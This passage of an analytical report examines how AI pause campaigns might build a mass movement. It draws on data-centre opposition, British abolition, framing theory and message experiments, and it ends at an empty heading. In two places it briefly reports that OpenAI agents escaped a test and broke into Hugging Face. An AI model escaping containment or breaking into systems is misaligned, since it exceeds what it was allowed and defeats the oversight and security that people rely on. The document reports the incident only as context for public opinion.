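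The reply also does not address the paper's claim that people cannot bear to engage with messages about their own deaths. Doctors in the disarmament movement toured the country describing what a bomb would do to the audience's own city, including the burns and the number of dead. If the claim were true, people should have stayed away or walked out.

The nuclear freeze campaign therefore shows that a mass movement can form around a harm that lies wholly in the future. It is much weaker evidence that one can form around a danger that is abstract and that people need experts to establish, because the danger of nuclear war was concrete and people did not need experts to tell them it existed.

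### Opposition to data centres

American opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models, has grown much faster than the pause groups. The research firm Data Center Watch (2026) counted 833 active opposition groups in 49 states by the end of March 2026. Its count three months earlier was 396, as Fortune (2026) reported. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) has the firm's figures for the following quarter:

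| | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition groups | 833 | 843 |
| Projects blocked or delayed | At least 75 | 45 |
| Value of those projects | About $130 billion | $68 billion |

The number of groups had almost stopped growing by the summer. Many of these projects may only be delayed. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, estimates that $64 billion of investment was halted in the third quarter, though this figure may not cover the same things as Data Center Watch's totals. Still, opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states over one weekend in July, while Stop the AI Race held protests in about 20 cities in November.

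They also win votes. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that favoured them. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) puts the vote against development at 77% and cites an estimate from the group Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. A campaign group has reasons to stress such a figure, but if it is even roughly right, money mattered less here than a simple reading of resource mobilisation theory would suggest.

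These results look better than those of the 1982 freeze ballots, in which about 60% voted in favour. But voters in 1982 could only give an opinion on a freeze, which only two governments could grant. A town that votes against rezoning a field has usually stopped the project there.

Some opponents of data centres have suffered the harm themselves, though this may not explain all of the opposition. Tom's Hardware describes a data centre project that used 29 million gallons of water before neighbours noticed their water pressure falling. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door he knocked on. Higher electricity bills can also affect people who live far from any data centre.

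Yet much of the opposition concerns harms that people expect. Only 8% of Americans who say they oppose data centres live near one, according to a survey reported by Fortune (2026). Local governments have also restricted data centres without a specific proposal to build one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several examples, including Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring communities, and Independence County, Arkansas, which banned data centres until 2031.

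Data-centre opponents and pause groups both object to something in the future. The residents of Harpersville can see what happened in another town, picture the same building on their own road, and go to a council that can reject it. They don't need an expert to tell them that data centres exist or use a lot of water. This fits the evidence from the draft lottery and the freeze, where people also acted before they were harmed, against a danger they had no reason to doubt was real.

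### Is this a movement about AI?

The opposition to data centres is a social movement by the usual definition, or at least several hundred local ones. Some researchers also count it as resistance to AI. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, mention blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri alongside British students' successful protests against an exam-grading algorithm. In the 43 disputes they analysed, people who had suffered a tangible harm usually started the challenge themselves, but unions and professional groups sometimes acted before any harm. They chose well-documented cases with specific demands, so their sample can't show how common either pattern is.

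People who oppose data centres mostly give reasons other than concerns about AI itself. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building one locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In a follow-up survey in April, half of opponents mentioned data centres' use of resources such as water and energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic, the loss of land or higher bills. Concerns about AI itself came up mostly among the remaining reasons.

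Gallup also found that only 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, a smaller share than opposed a data centre. Presumably few people think a data centre is more likely than a reactor to cause a local disaster. The comparison suggests that people don't rank local projects by the worst thing that could happen, which is a problem for campaigners whose whole case rests on that outcome.

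*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) provides the best test of whether opposition to data centres is part of a growing revolt against AI. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in one that ended in July, but views of AI did not worsen, as they should have if the two were linked in this way. The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years was 39%, statistically unchanged from 42% in the spring, and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at about two thirds.

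The same survey found that 54% of people who never used AI expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. The two groups differed little on data centres, which 64% of non-users and 60% of frequent users opposed. Someone can evidently use a chatbot every day and expect it to benefit the country, yet still not want a data centre nearby.

There is a case for a looser connection. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people see AI as one of a wider set of forces making life more pressured and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. On that view, a resident angry about her electricity bill may already resent the power of AI companies, even if she has no opinion about superintelligence. That would make her easier to recruit for a campaign about who controls AI than for one about extinction. But there is no sign in the Annenberg figures that four months of rising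 anger about data centres made people keener to regulate AI.

Stopping data centres could still slow AI down, whatever the opponents' reasons. But a company that loses one site can look for another, and the rules often leave room for compromise. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many of the November measures apply only above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts of electrical demand, and advises developers that paying for their own infrastructure or generating power on site may help. A company that did this, kept the noise down and used little water would meet most of the objections that people gave to Gallup, and could then train larger models in the building than before.

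## Acting on behalf of others: conscience constituents

People who fight a local data centre mostly want to protect their own water, land and bills. Other campaigners seek nothing for themselves, and some have won. If people will work for years to spare strangers from harm, it matters less to a campaign for an AI pause that none of its supporters has been harmed by a loss of control over AI.

### What McCarthy and Zald expected of outside supporters

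In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) distinguished between a movement's adherents, who believe in its goals; its constituents, who give it money, time or other resources; and its beneficiaries, who stand to gain from it.

When farmworkers strike, a worker on the picket line is a beneficiary, an adherent and a constituent. A worker who thinks the strike is foolish is still a beneficiary, because he would get the higher wage too. A student who approves of the strike is a conscience adherent, and she becomes a conscience constituent when she sends money to the strike fund.

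McCarthy and Zald expected conscience constituents to matter more as countries grew richer. The people with the most money to spare have the fewest complaints about their own lives, so a movement for poor people has to raise much of its money from people who aren't poor. That money pays for professional staff, who recruit beneficiaries mainly to influence politicians. When Congress was considering Medicare, public health insurance for the elderly, the American Medical Association claimed that old people weren't complaining about their care, so a lobbying group set up by the union federation AFL-CIO organised old people to complain.

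McCarthy and Zald also called conscience constituents fickle. Someone who cares about one group of strangers usually cares about several, and can switch support from one to another. Donors who never meet other supporters are the least reliable. They compared these donors' gifts to spending on inessential goods, which varies with the time of year and the donor's mood and bank balance.

These were hypotheses, drawn mostly from American movements of the left. The reading list for *Soc 924*, a sociology course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls some of them clearly wrong and others quite useful. William Gamson, who studied 53 American protest groups, found that acting for others made little difference to whether a group succeeded.

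Outside supporters can also quarrel with the people they want to help. Marx and Useem (1971), in *Majority Involvement in Minority Movements*, compared white activists in the American antislavery and civil rights movements with high-caste Hindus in the campaign against Untouchability in India. In all three movements, outsiders brought money, skills and contacts, and were often essential at the start. They also made a disproportionate share of the decisions. Only three Black people officially attended the 1833 conference that founded the American Anti-Slavery Society. Beneficiaries tended to want faster and more radical change, and they resented outsiders who were free to leave.

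Only 7% of the white volunteers who went to the American South in the summer of 1965 stayed into the autumn. This is weak evidence that they were fickle, since many were presumably students with courses to return to, and Marx and Useem had no comparable figure for Black activists. They also cite surveys in which most Black Americans approved of white participation, so the resentment may have been largely confined to activists.

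### British abolition

The campaign against the British slave trade is the most famous success of conscience constituents. It took a long time:

- 1787: campaigners founded a national committee in London.
- 1792: petitions against the trade had about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the adult male population. The House of Commons passed a bill and the Lords shelved it.
- 1807: Parliament banned the slave trade.
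- 1833: Parliament passed a law to free the slaves in its West Indian colonies, after a period of compulsory "apprenticeship". It paid their owners £20 million.
- 1838: Parliament ended apprenticeship early, after another round of petitions.
- 1867: Cuba banned slave imports, which finally ended the Atlantic trade.

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives and an average of 1.8% of national income a year over its sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest is lost trade and higher sugar prices, so the total depends on what Britain would have earned without the campaign. Even a much lower figure would be remarkable for a policy that mainly benefited foreigners and colonial slaves.

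These supporters were not fickle, and McCarthy and Zald's warning about donors who never meet didn't apply to them. Most of the organising and money came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They already met every week in their congregations, and by 1831 the national Anti-Slavery Society had 1,300 local societies.

British abolitionists also feared for their own country, and in Kaufmann and Pape's account this was their strongest motive. They believed that God punished nations for their sins, and many saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as the start of that punishment. Much of the motivation for the best-known movement on behalf of others therefore came from an expected catastrophe at home, which its members knew about from scripture and sermons. PauseAI's members are in a similar position, except that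 most people today need persuading that AI could escape human control, whereas most people in Georgian Britain already believed in God.

The abolitionists never had a majority in Parliament. They won in 1807 partly because a ruling class under pressure for reform found it easier to give up the slave trade than its control of elections. After Parliament extended the vote in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of the electorate and often decided which party governed. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargain a "saintly logroll", in which a mainstream party adopts a moral cause because it needs the activists' votes or good name. They suggest that a country will almost never accept high costs purely to help foreigners, and is most likely to accept them as part of a campaign to reform itself. They acknowledge that this theory rests on one case. If it is right, a pause would have a better chance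 as one demand in a popular campaign about corporate power than on its own.

For decades, British law failed to stop the slave trade because slavers switched to other countries' flags. Ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but the big change came when Brazil outlawed the trade in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape give Britain more of the credit, since its warships had been burning slave ships in Brazilian harbours that summer.

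### Animal advocacy

In 1824, William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, also helped found the society now called the RSPCA. Conscience constituents evidently take up several causes, though neither man abandoned abolition for animal welfare.

Animal advocates have won many laws over the past two centuries. Britain banned cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822 and regulated experiments on live animals in 1876. The European Union decided in 1999 to ban barren battery cages from 2012. In 2018, about 63% of California voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces.

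Advocates have made little progress on the larger question of whether people should farm and eat animals at all. Voters will ban cages when this raises the price of eggs slightly, but very few people stop eating eggs. World meat production is about five times what it was in the early 1960s. In Gallup's polls, 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4% in 2023.

Animals can't march, vote or testify, so campaigners avoid the conflicts that Marx and Useem described, but nobody can settle whether a larger cage is progress or a betrayal. Secretly filmed footage from farms partly replaces testimony. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen reported in 1995 that animal rights groups relied heavily on such material to recruit strangers, whereas anti-nuclear protesters more often joined through people they knew.

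The movement also depends on large donors, as McCarthy and Zald would have expected. One of the biggest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It is also a major funder of AI safety work.

Abolition and animal advocacy both outlasted their founders, which counts against the idea that conscience constituents soon lose interest. But these two famous causes may not be typical, since campaigns whose donors left early would have been easy to forget.

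### Are AI campaigners acting for themselves?

Loss of control would threaten everyone alive, so anyone who marches for a pause would also gain from one. If that is why people march, their participation is hard to explain because of the free-rider problem, not because it is altruistic. The economist Mancur Olson set out this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A pause would protect the people who stayed at home as well as those who marched, and one extra marcher hardly affects whether it happens, so a selfish person would leave the marching to others.

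Suppose 10,000 marchers, contributing equally, would together cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Each marcher would then cut each person's risk by 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. American regulators value a reduction of that size at roughly $10 to $15 per person, so the marcher's own benefit is small compensation for an afternoon. But the reduction applies to all eight billion people alive, so each marcher would save 8,000 lives on average.

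These figures are invented and greatly overstate the effect of marching, but whatever the true effect, the benefit to everyone is billions of times larger than the benefit to the marcher. Even if every supporter is a beneficiary, those who turn up are probably thinking of other people too, or enjoying the company. Olson thought large groups needed rewards that only participants receive, such as insurance for union members. McCarthy and Zald counted the friendships people make in local chapters as another such reward.

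Campaigners can also argue for a pause on behalf of future generations, who would never exist if humanity went extinct. The unborn can't join, donate or testify, so anyone who campaigns for them is a conscience constituent. Young climate strikers could say that they would live in the future they were defending. AI campaigners are protecting themselves if they expect superintelligence in their lifetimes, as a 30-year-old who forecasts it for 2030 does, but a 70-year-old who forecasts it for 2080 is protecting others.

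The two cases should produce different movements:

| | Supporters act as beneficiaries | Supporters act as conscience constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | All classes and countries, especially the young | Educated, better-off people, often with other causes |
| Funding | Many small gifts, or a few rich people with a stake | Foundations and large donors, who pay for staff |
| Staying power | Rises and falls with the apparent danger | Falls when donors find another cause |

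### Who joins and funds AI groups

Recent volunteers look more like beneficiaries. According to *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Such a threat would affect the people who heard the warning as well as future generations. The group Pull the Plug has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, which is also consistent with their being beneficiaries, though young people are common at protests of every kind.

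The organisers look more like conscience constituents. One of Pull the Plug's two founders had earlier helped found Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that PauseAI US's organising director began his career in environmental policy. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI Is on the March*, describe a small movement concentrated in rich countries, although loss of control would be no less deadly in poor ones. Rich countries also have most of the AI companies, so the movement's location doesn't settle the question.

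Funding fits the second column better. Pull The Plug's *About Us* lists a fundraiser, campaigners and other specialists, and mentions money from memberships, foundations and individuals. Its organisers told the newspaper that an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry backs the group. But a rich person who fears for his own life might also fund a whole campaign, so we can't infer a donor's motive from a large donation.

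Relying on such donors opens groups to the charge that they speak for nobody. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week, named no donors on its public pages, and employed a strategist who also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. It cites a sceptic who called the campaign astroturf, a fake grassroots movement. But the article is hostile to the campaign, and unions have always paid organisers. Secrecy about donors is harder to defend in a group that demands public control of AI.

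Protest groups also get little AI safety funding, according to Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. This is an appeal for donations by a founder of such a group, so it isn't a neutral estimate. On the funding site Manifund, Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 to study why so few people who worry about AI join campaigns. Foundations, charities and individual donors fund the lab, which works on climate and animals as well as AI.

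Unions could supply the dues-paying members that these groups lack. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. But an endorsement takes little commitment, and union members have more immediate reasons than extinction to want limits on AI. PauseAI dates only from 2023, so it is too early to judge how long anyone will stay involved.

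### The abolition analogy

Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the abolitionists. He told Transformer that they were "very successful, very quickly" in changing the public's mind. He also said they won even though slavery was embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish.

British public opinion turned against the slave trade quickly. There was no significant campaign against it in 1780, and the great petitions came only five years after the London committee began. Parliament was much slower. As Transformer points out, the ban took two decades and full emancipation three more, which is too long for people who expect artificial general intelligence soon.

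The abolitionists also had witnesses. Olaudah Equiano published an account of his enslavement in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it, and Mary Prince published hers in 1831. Readers might disagree about what Parliament should do, but they couldn't reasonably doubt that the harm was real. Nobody can give such an account of losing control of AI. A former employee like Coxon can describe only what he has seen and what he fears.

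Parliament could also ban the slave trade alone in 1807 because Britain had time to stop other countries later. The trade continued under foreign flags, and Britain spent the next sixty years bribing and threatening other governments until it stopped. A country that paused AI development alone might not get that chance if a rival went on to build a system that nobody could control.

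## Presenting a future risk as an injustice

Olaudah Equiano could name people who had wronged him, but campaigners who warn of losing control of AI have to present the risk itself as a wrong. Charlie Harrison, who looked to the protests against GM crops for lessons about AI, advises them to do this. Whether it can work depends on why people accept one account of a problem over another.

### What a collective action frame has to do

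In an article of 1988, Snow and Benford gave a collective action frame three tasks. PauseAI's version would run roughly like this:

- Diagnosis: companies are racing to build AI that they may be unable to control.
- Remedy: governments should agree a treaty that pauses work on the most powerful systems.
- Call to act: politicians won't negotiate such a treaty unless voters press them.

When campaigners stress how serious a threat is, they can weaken the belief that it can be prevented. Benford reported in 1993 that American disarmament activists who dwelt on how terrible and how close nuclear war was could stop believing that they could prevent it. A speaker who tells a crowd that everyone will be dead in five years runs the same risk.

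William Gamson's *Talking Politics* (1992) describes three components of the frames that lead to protest. Injustice is moral indignation at a harm, agency is the belief that people like us can do something about it, and identity is a sense of who "we" are and who is on the other side. Gamson listened to 37 small groups of working people in the Boston area discuss four public issues. He heard much less indignation about nuclear power than about factory closures or affirmative action.

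He thought indignation needed a more concrete target than human nature or "the system". The target doesn't have to be the right one. Someone can be furious with a factory manager over a closure that was really caused by a change in exchange rates.

### Why loss of control is hard to frame

Benford and Snow later listed six conditions for frame resonance. Half of them affect whether people believe the frame, and half affect whether it matters to them. Loss of control does well on some of them:

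| Condition | How loss of control does |
|---|---|
| Campaigners' words and conduct match | Well for pause groups, badly for company staff who warn of extinction and stay in their jobs |
| The audience can see evidence | Badly until 2026, when some incidents became public |
| The audience trusts the speakers | Mixed: the best-known speakers include the heads of AI companies |
| The frame appeals to values people hold strongly | Well, since nearly everyone wants to live |
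| It fits people's own experience | Badly, since most people know AI as a helpful tool |
| It fits stories people already know | Too well, since the best-known stories are films |

A future risk is hard to present as an injustice largely because it lacks victims. In an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab put anger at a shared injustice first among five ingredients of a movement, and said that grievances about AI remained fragmented. One person resents a chatbot that imitates her drawings, another resents a program that rejected his job application, and most people enjoy using ChatGPT.

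Blame is also hard to place, because each AI company can say that a rival would carry on if it stopped. That puts the blame on a race nobody chose, and it is hard to make people angry at a race. Unions faced this problem well before AI. When factory owners blamed closures on foreign competition, unions often persuaded workers that managers had a choice. Pause campaigners can argue the same about AI companies, and it helps them that the companies' leaders are few and famous.

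The evidence may be a bigger problem because it is an argument with several steps, whereas people can understand a photograph of a flooded street without one. For the danger to arise, future AI systems would have to become more capable than people, pursue goals that nobody intended, and resist attempts to stop them. A listener who rejects any one of these steps can dismiss the whole danger.

### Does an injustice need a present victim?

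Campaigners can argue in at least three ways that AI development is already an injustice. They can say that companies impose a deadly risk on people who never agreed to it, that company leaders warn of disaster but continue developing AI, or that a few people will benefit while everyone else bears the harms.

**Risk without consent.** Most people accept that imposing a risk can be wrong even when nobody gets hurt. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed a crime, though very few drunken journeys end in a death. So a low probability of harm doesn't stop people from condemning those who risk it. But it is well known that drunk drivers kill, and the campaign against them relied heavily on people who had died. Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter.

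The complaint that people never consented to a risk works only if they think the risk is large or the reason for taking it is poor. Hardly anyone objects to sober drivers, for example, though they endanger pedestrians without asking them. AI campaigners therefore still depend largely on convincing people that the risk is large, which many listeners doubt. But the complaint does have a clear remedy: if the wrong is that nobody asked the public, the citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants would put it right, whatever they decided.

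**Leaders who warn and continue.** Campaigners who use this frame don't need a victim, and they can name the culprits and quote them. They can also draw on existing doubts about AI companies. In a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

Distrust can also work against the frame. A listener who thinks Sam Altman is dishonest may dismiss his warnings as sales talk meant to make his product sound powerful, and conclude that he is a hypocrite and that there is no danger. A listener who trusts him may accept his reasons for continuing, such as that a less careful company would otherwise get there first. The frame arouses the right kind of anger only in people who believe his warnings and reject his reasons for continuing.

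Campaigners who object that the gains from AI are shared unequally can point to people who have already lost something, such as illustrators and junior office staff. But people who share this objection will want a larger share of the gains. According to a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the American public should hold stakes in AI companies. Citizens would then gain financially when those companies grew, so satisfying this grievance could make a pause in AI development less popular.

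The complaint with the clearest present victims thus leads least naturally to a pause. The other two make sense without a present victim, but people may not feel them strongly enough to act.

### Experiments on concern

An honours project led by Tabi Ward, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, comes closest to testing whether a victim has to be real. In the project, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or harmful chatbots. For each risk, some read about a single victim and others read statistics about the scale of the problem. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

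The most effective story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was set in the future and was the only invented story; the others came from news reports. An imaginary victim can evidently arouse more concern than a real one. But this doesn't show that a story about AI systems escaping human control would work as well, because people already know what nerve agents do, and in a story about one, a person chooses to use the weapon.

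Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. People were still much more worried about the immediate harms. This is evidence against some critics' fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. The study consisted of three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The researchers preregistered the experiments, publishing their plan of analysis beforehand so that they couldn't choose a flattering one afterwards.

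This is good news for coalitions, since a group that talks about extinction doesn't seem to undermine one that talks about bias. It is weaker evidence about politics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that governments and funders might still neglect present harms even if individual readers don't. A regulator with ten staff has to choose between problems that a member of the public can worry about at the same time.

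Concern can also be widespread without leading many people to protest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### Experiments on willingness to act

To measure something closer to action, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages, so those who completed the survey saw each message about three times.

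Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were the weakest themes, and existential risk was the worst or second worst in most groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, coming fourth. The low score for inequality is a bad sign for campaigners who want to complain about unequal gains, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it more strongly than to any other theme.

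The method forces people to choose between messages, so it can rank them well but can't show whether any of them works. There would be a first and a last place whether all 18 messages would persuade someone to sign a petition or none would. Three messages are also a small sample of what campaigners might say about a theme, and a single badly received sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the score for mental health.

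A high score for jobs also doesn't mean that people will protest about them. In the same project's focus groups, participants cared a lot about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Gamson's terms, they had a grievance without an injustice frame, because they weren't blaming anyone.

Social Change Lab ran a more direct test in Britain in March 2026. The only figures available come from the entrepreneur's forum post, which describes a preregistered trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. An index of how far each harm mobilised people gave these scores:

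| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction came last of all the harms tested, as it did in the American survey. The best reason to believe this finding is that it appeared in two studies that used different methods in different countries. Messages about jobs did less well than in the American survey, but that survey had no environmental messages, so the two results are compatible.

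The size of the gap is much less certain. The Lab doesn't explain in the post how it calculated the index, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. Suppose people rated their willingness to act on a seven-point scale, and the average was 3.00 for those who read nothing about AI, 3.07 for those who read about extinction and 3.50 for those who read about the environment. If the index measured the increase over reading nothing, and the largest increase, here the environment's, was set to 100, extinction would score 14. The two averages would still differ by less than half a point.

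The post also carelessly credits Trippenbach and colleagues with the idea that extinction fails because the story has no hero or victim, which is not one of the three barriers in their paper.

According to the same post, the Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were more likely to act on harms that were happening now or that affected people they felt responsible for. This fits Gamson's theory and the earlier research on collective action. But the Lab could randomise only what people read, not how angry they became, so the people who got angry may have been those who sign petitions about most things.

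Other researchers have found that messages about near-term harms can change opinions about policy. In a preregistered experiment in 2025, Abel Brodeur and colleagues gave people positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The negative messages raised support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. The messages had similar effects whether they came from a scientist or a journalist, so campaigners may not need to find an expert to deliver messages about energy and water.

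### Warnings from company leaders

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, is directly relevant to the frame about leaders who warn of catastrophe but keep developing AI. It reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

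In August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had treated warnings of catastrophe as scaremongering now found them plausible.

Engagious gives no scores and doesn't say how many people took part. Besides changing the story between July and August, it added an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The new story probably accounts for most of the difference in response, since participants talked about it, but a proper experiment would have changed only the story. The July script also used the leaders as witnesses to the danger. Attacking them for ignoring their own warnings might have worked better with people who already disliked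 them.

The groups supported all six regulations that Engagious described to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six included government testing, a duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch" for emergencies, but not a pause.

### Experiments and evidence on real action

Over a quarter of the participants in Social Change Lab's trial, at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is more people than have attended any AI protest so far. But signing a petition at the end of a survey takes a few seconds, and regulation is a much milder demand than a pause.

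The post doesn't include the number of people who signed after reading about each harm, which is the figure campaigners most need. In its appeal on Manifund, the Lab planned eight versions of its message experiment. If the trial kept to that number, about 430 people read each version, and a gap of less than about six percentage points between two signing rates could easily be due to chance. The Lab also listed as a risk to the project that messages that work in a survey might fail outside it.

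Non-survey evidence gives some reason to doubt that anger is enough. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes research by Stefan Leach and colleagues on petitions shared on social media. Outrage helped petitions spread but didn't reliably bring in signatures. This doesn't quite contradict the Lab, which asked about the anger readers felt, whereas Leach and colleagues looked at anger in what people posted. Someone can share a furious message without feeling angry, for example because it is entertaining.

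Naming an enemy might also drive some people away. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) studied attitudes to AI and automation among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, with signatures on Change.org petitions as one measure. It concluded that politicising AI makes people harder to mobilise. The study was about AI's effects on the economy, so the result may not apply to the risk of losing control of AI. But an injustice frame needs someone to blame, and it is hard to blame powerful people without making an issue political.

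Campaigns may find it easier to give people a sense of agency than a sense of injustice. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people. The researchers told some participants about the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, and showed others a short fictional film about campaigners who helped to bring it about. The facts alone had no effect on advocacy. The film raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19% and made people 54% more likely to look up information about climate marches, without showing anyone suffering. But the film could draw on the passage of a real law, and pause groups have no comparable victory to portray.

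For action that takes more effort than a click, the only evidence is the record of the campaigns themselves. The forum post compares the 300 people who marched in London in February with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. That comparison isn't fair, because marching takes far longer than signing. Comparing protests with other protests is fairer, and the 142 held against data centres in one July weekend also indicate that near harms move more people. The experiments point the same way, but none of this evidence shows that the risk of extinction moves nobody.

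### The bridging argument

Many people conclude that campaigners should recruit supporters by talking about near-term harms and then introduce them to catastrophic risk. People who make this bridging argument often combine two different claims.

One claim is that people will change their minds. For example, a parent who joins a campaign about chatbots learns that companies can't fully control what their models do, and comes to see why that matters for more powerful systems. The other is that they don't need to, because the same laws deal with both kinds of harm. Trippenbach and colleagues rely mainly on the second claim. They expect anger about jobs and children to create demand for regulation, which experts can then turn into rules that also cover catastrophic risks.

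The forum post cites Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after Instagram had shown her harmful material. Her father's campaign helped to bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content she saw. The entrepreneur suggests that testing, incident reporting and independent oversight of AI could come about in a similar way, though he calls this overlap the least proven part of his case. Even if he is right, such laws would help groups that want AI made safer much more than groups that want a pause, because a company can report every incident and keep training larger models.

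Transformer notes that climate campaigners made a global problem tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Car exhaust contains both the fumes that harm children's lungs and the carbon dioxide that warms the planet, so taking a car off the road addresses both problems. By contrast, a company could stop its chatbot from flirting with teenagers without changing the risk of losing control of AI. Data centres are a closer parallel to cars, because companies train their most capable models in them.

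There is some evidence that people who join one cause go on to join others. McAdam compared the volunteers who went to Mississippi in 1964 with applicants who were accepted but stayed home. The two groups started with similar politics, but those who went were more active in later movements, including those against the Vietnam War and for women's rights. However, spending a summer with people who risked their lives together is a much stronger experience than signing a petition about chatbots, and the later causes appealed to much the same beliefs as the first.

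A former PauseAI worker once believed the bridging argument but gave it up. He had reasoned that people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to accept the moral case, so people who wanted a pause for any reason would come to accept the case about extinction. But PauseAI found it hard to recruit people who had other reasons for wanting a pause. The organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, and nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention. He also came to think that success would have taken the movement in the wrong direction.

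This is one person's account of a few attempts, and a shared Facebook post is a weak test because most members of a large group never see it. The artists may also have looked at PauseAI's material and noticed that copyright wasn't its main concern. Still, he reports what happened when he tried the approach, whereas people who make the bridging argument have mostly offered analogies.

He now thinks campaigners should protest in response to current events but still focus mainly on extinction. PauseAI did this in 2025 when it protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices, accusing the company of breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul. A broken promise makes a good injustice frame because it has already happened, a named company is responsible, and nobody needs to have been hurt. However, only a few dozen people came to the protest.

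The February march suggests that campaigners with different concerns can work together without converting anyone. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that PauseAI and Pull the Plug, which concentrates on existing harms, turned out in equal numbers, so the alliance roughly doubled the crowd. We can't tell from this whether Pull the Plug's supporters would turn up for a march about extinction alone.

### An experiment that could settle it

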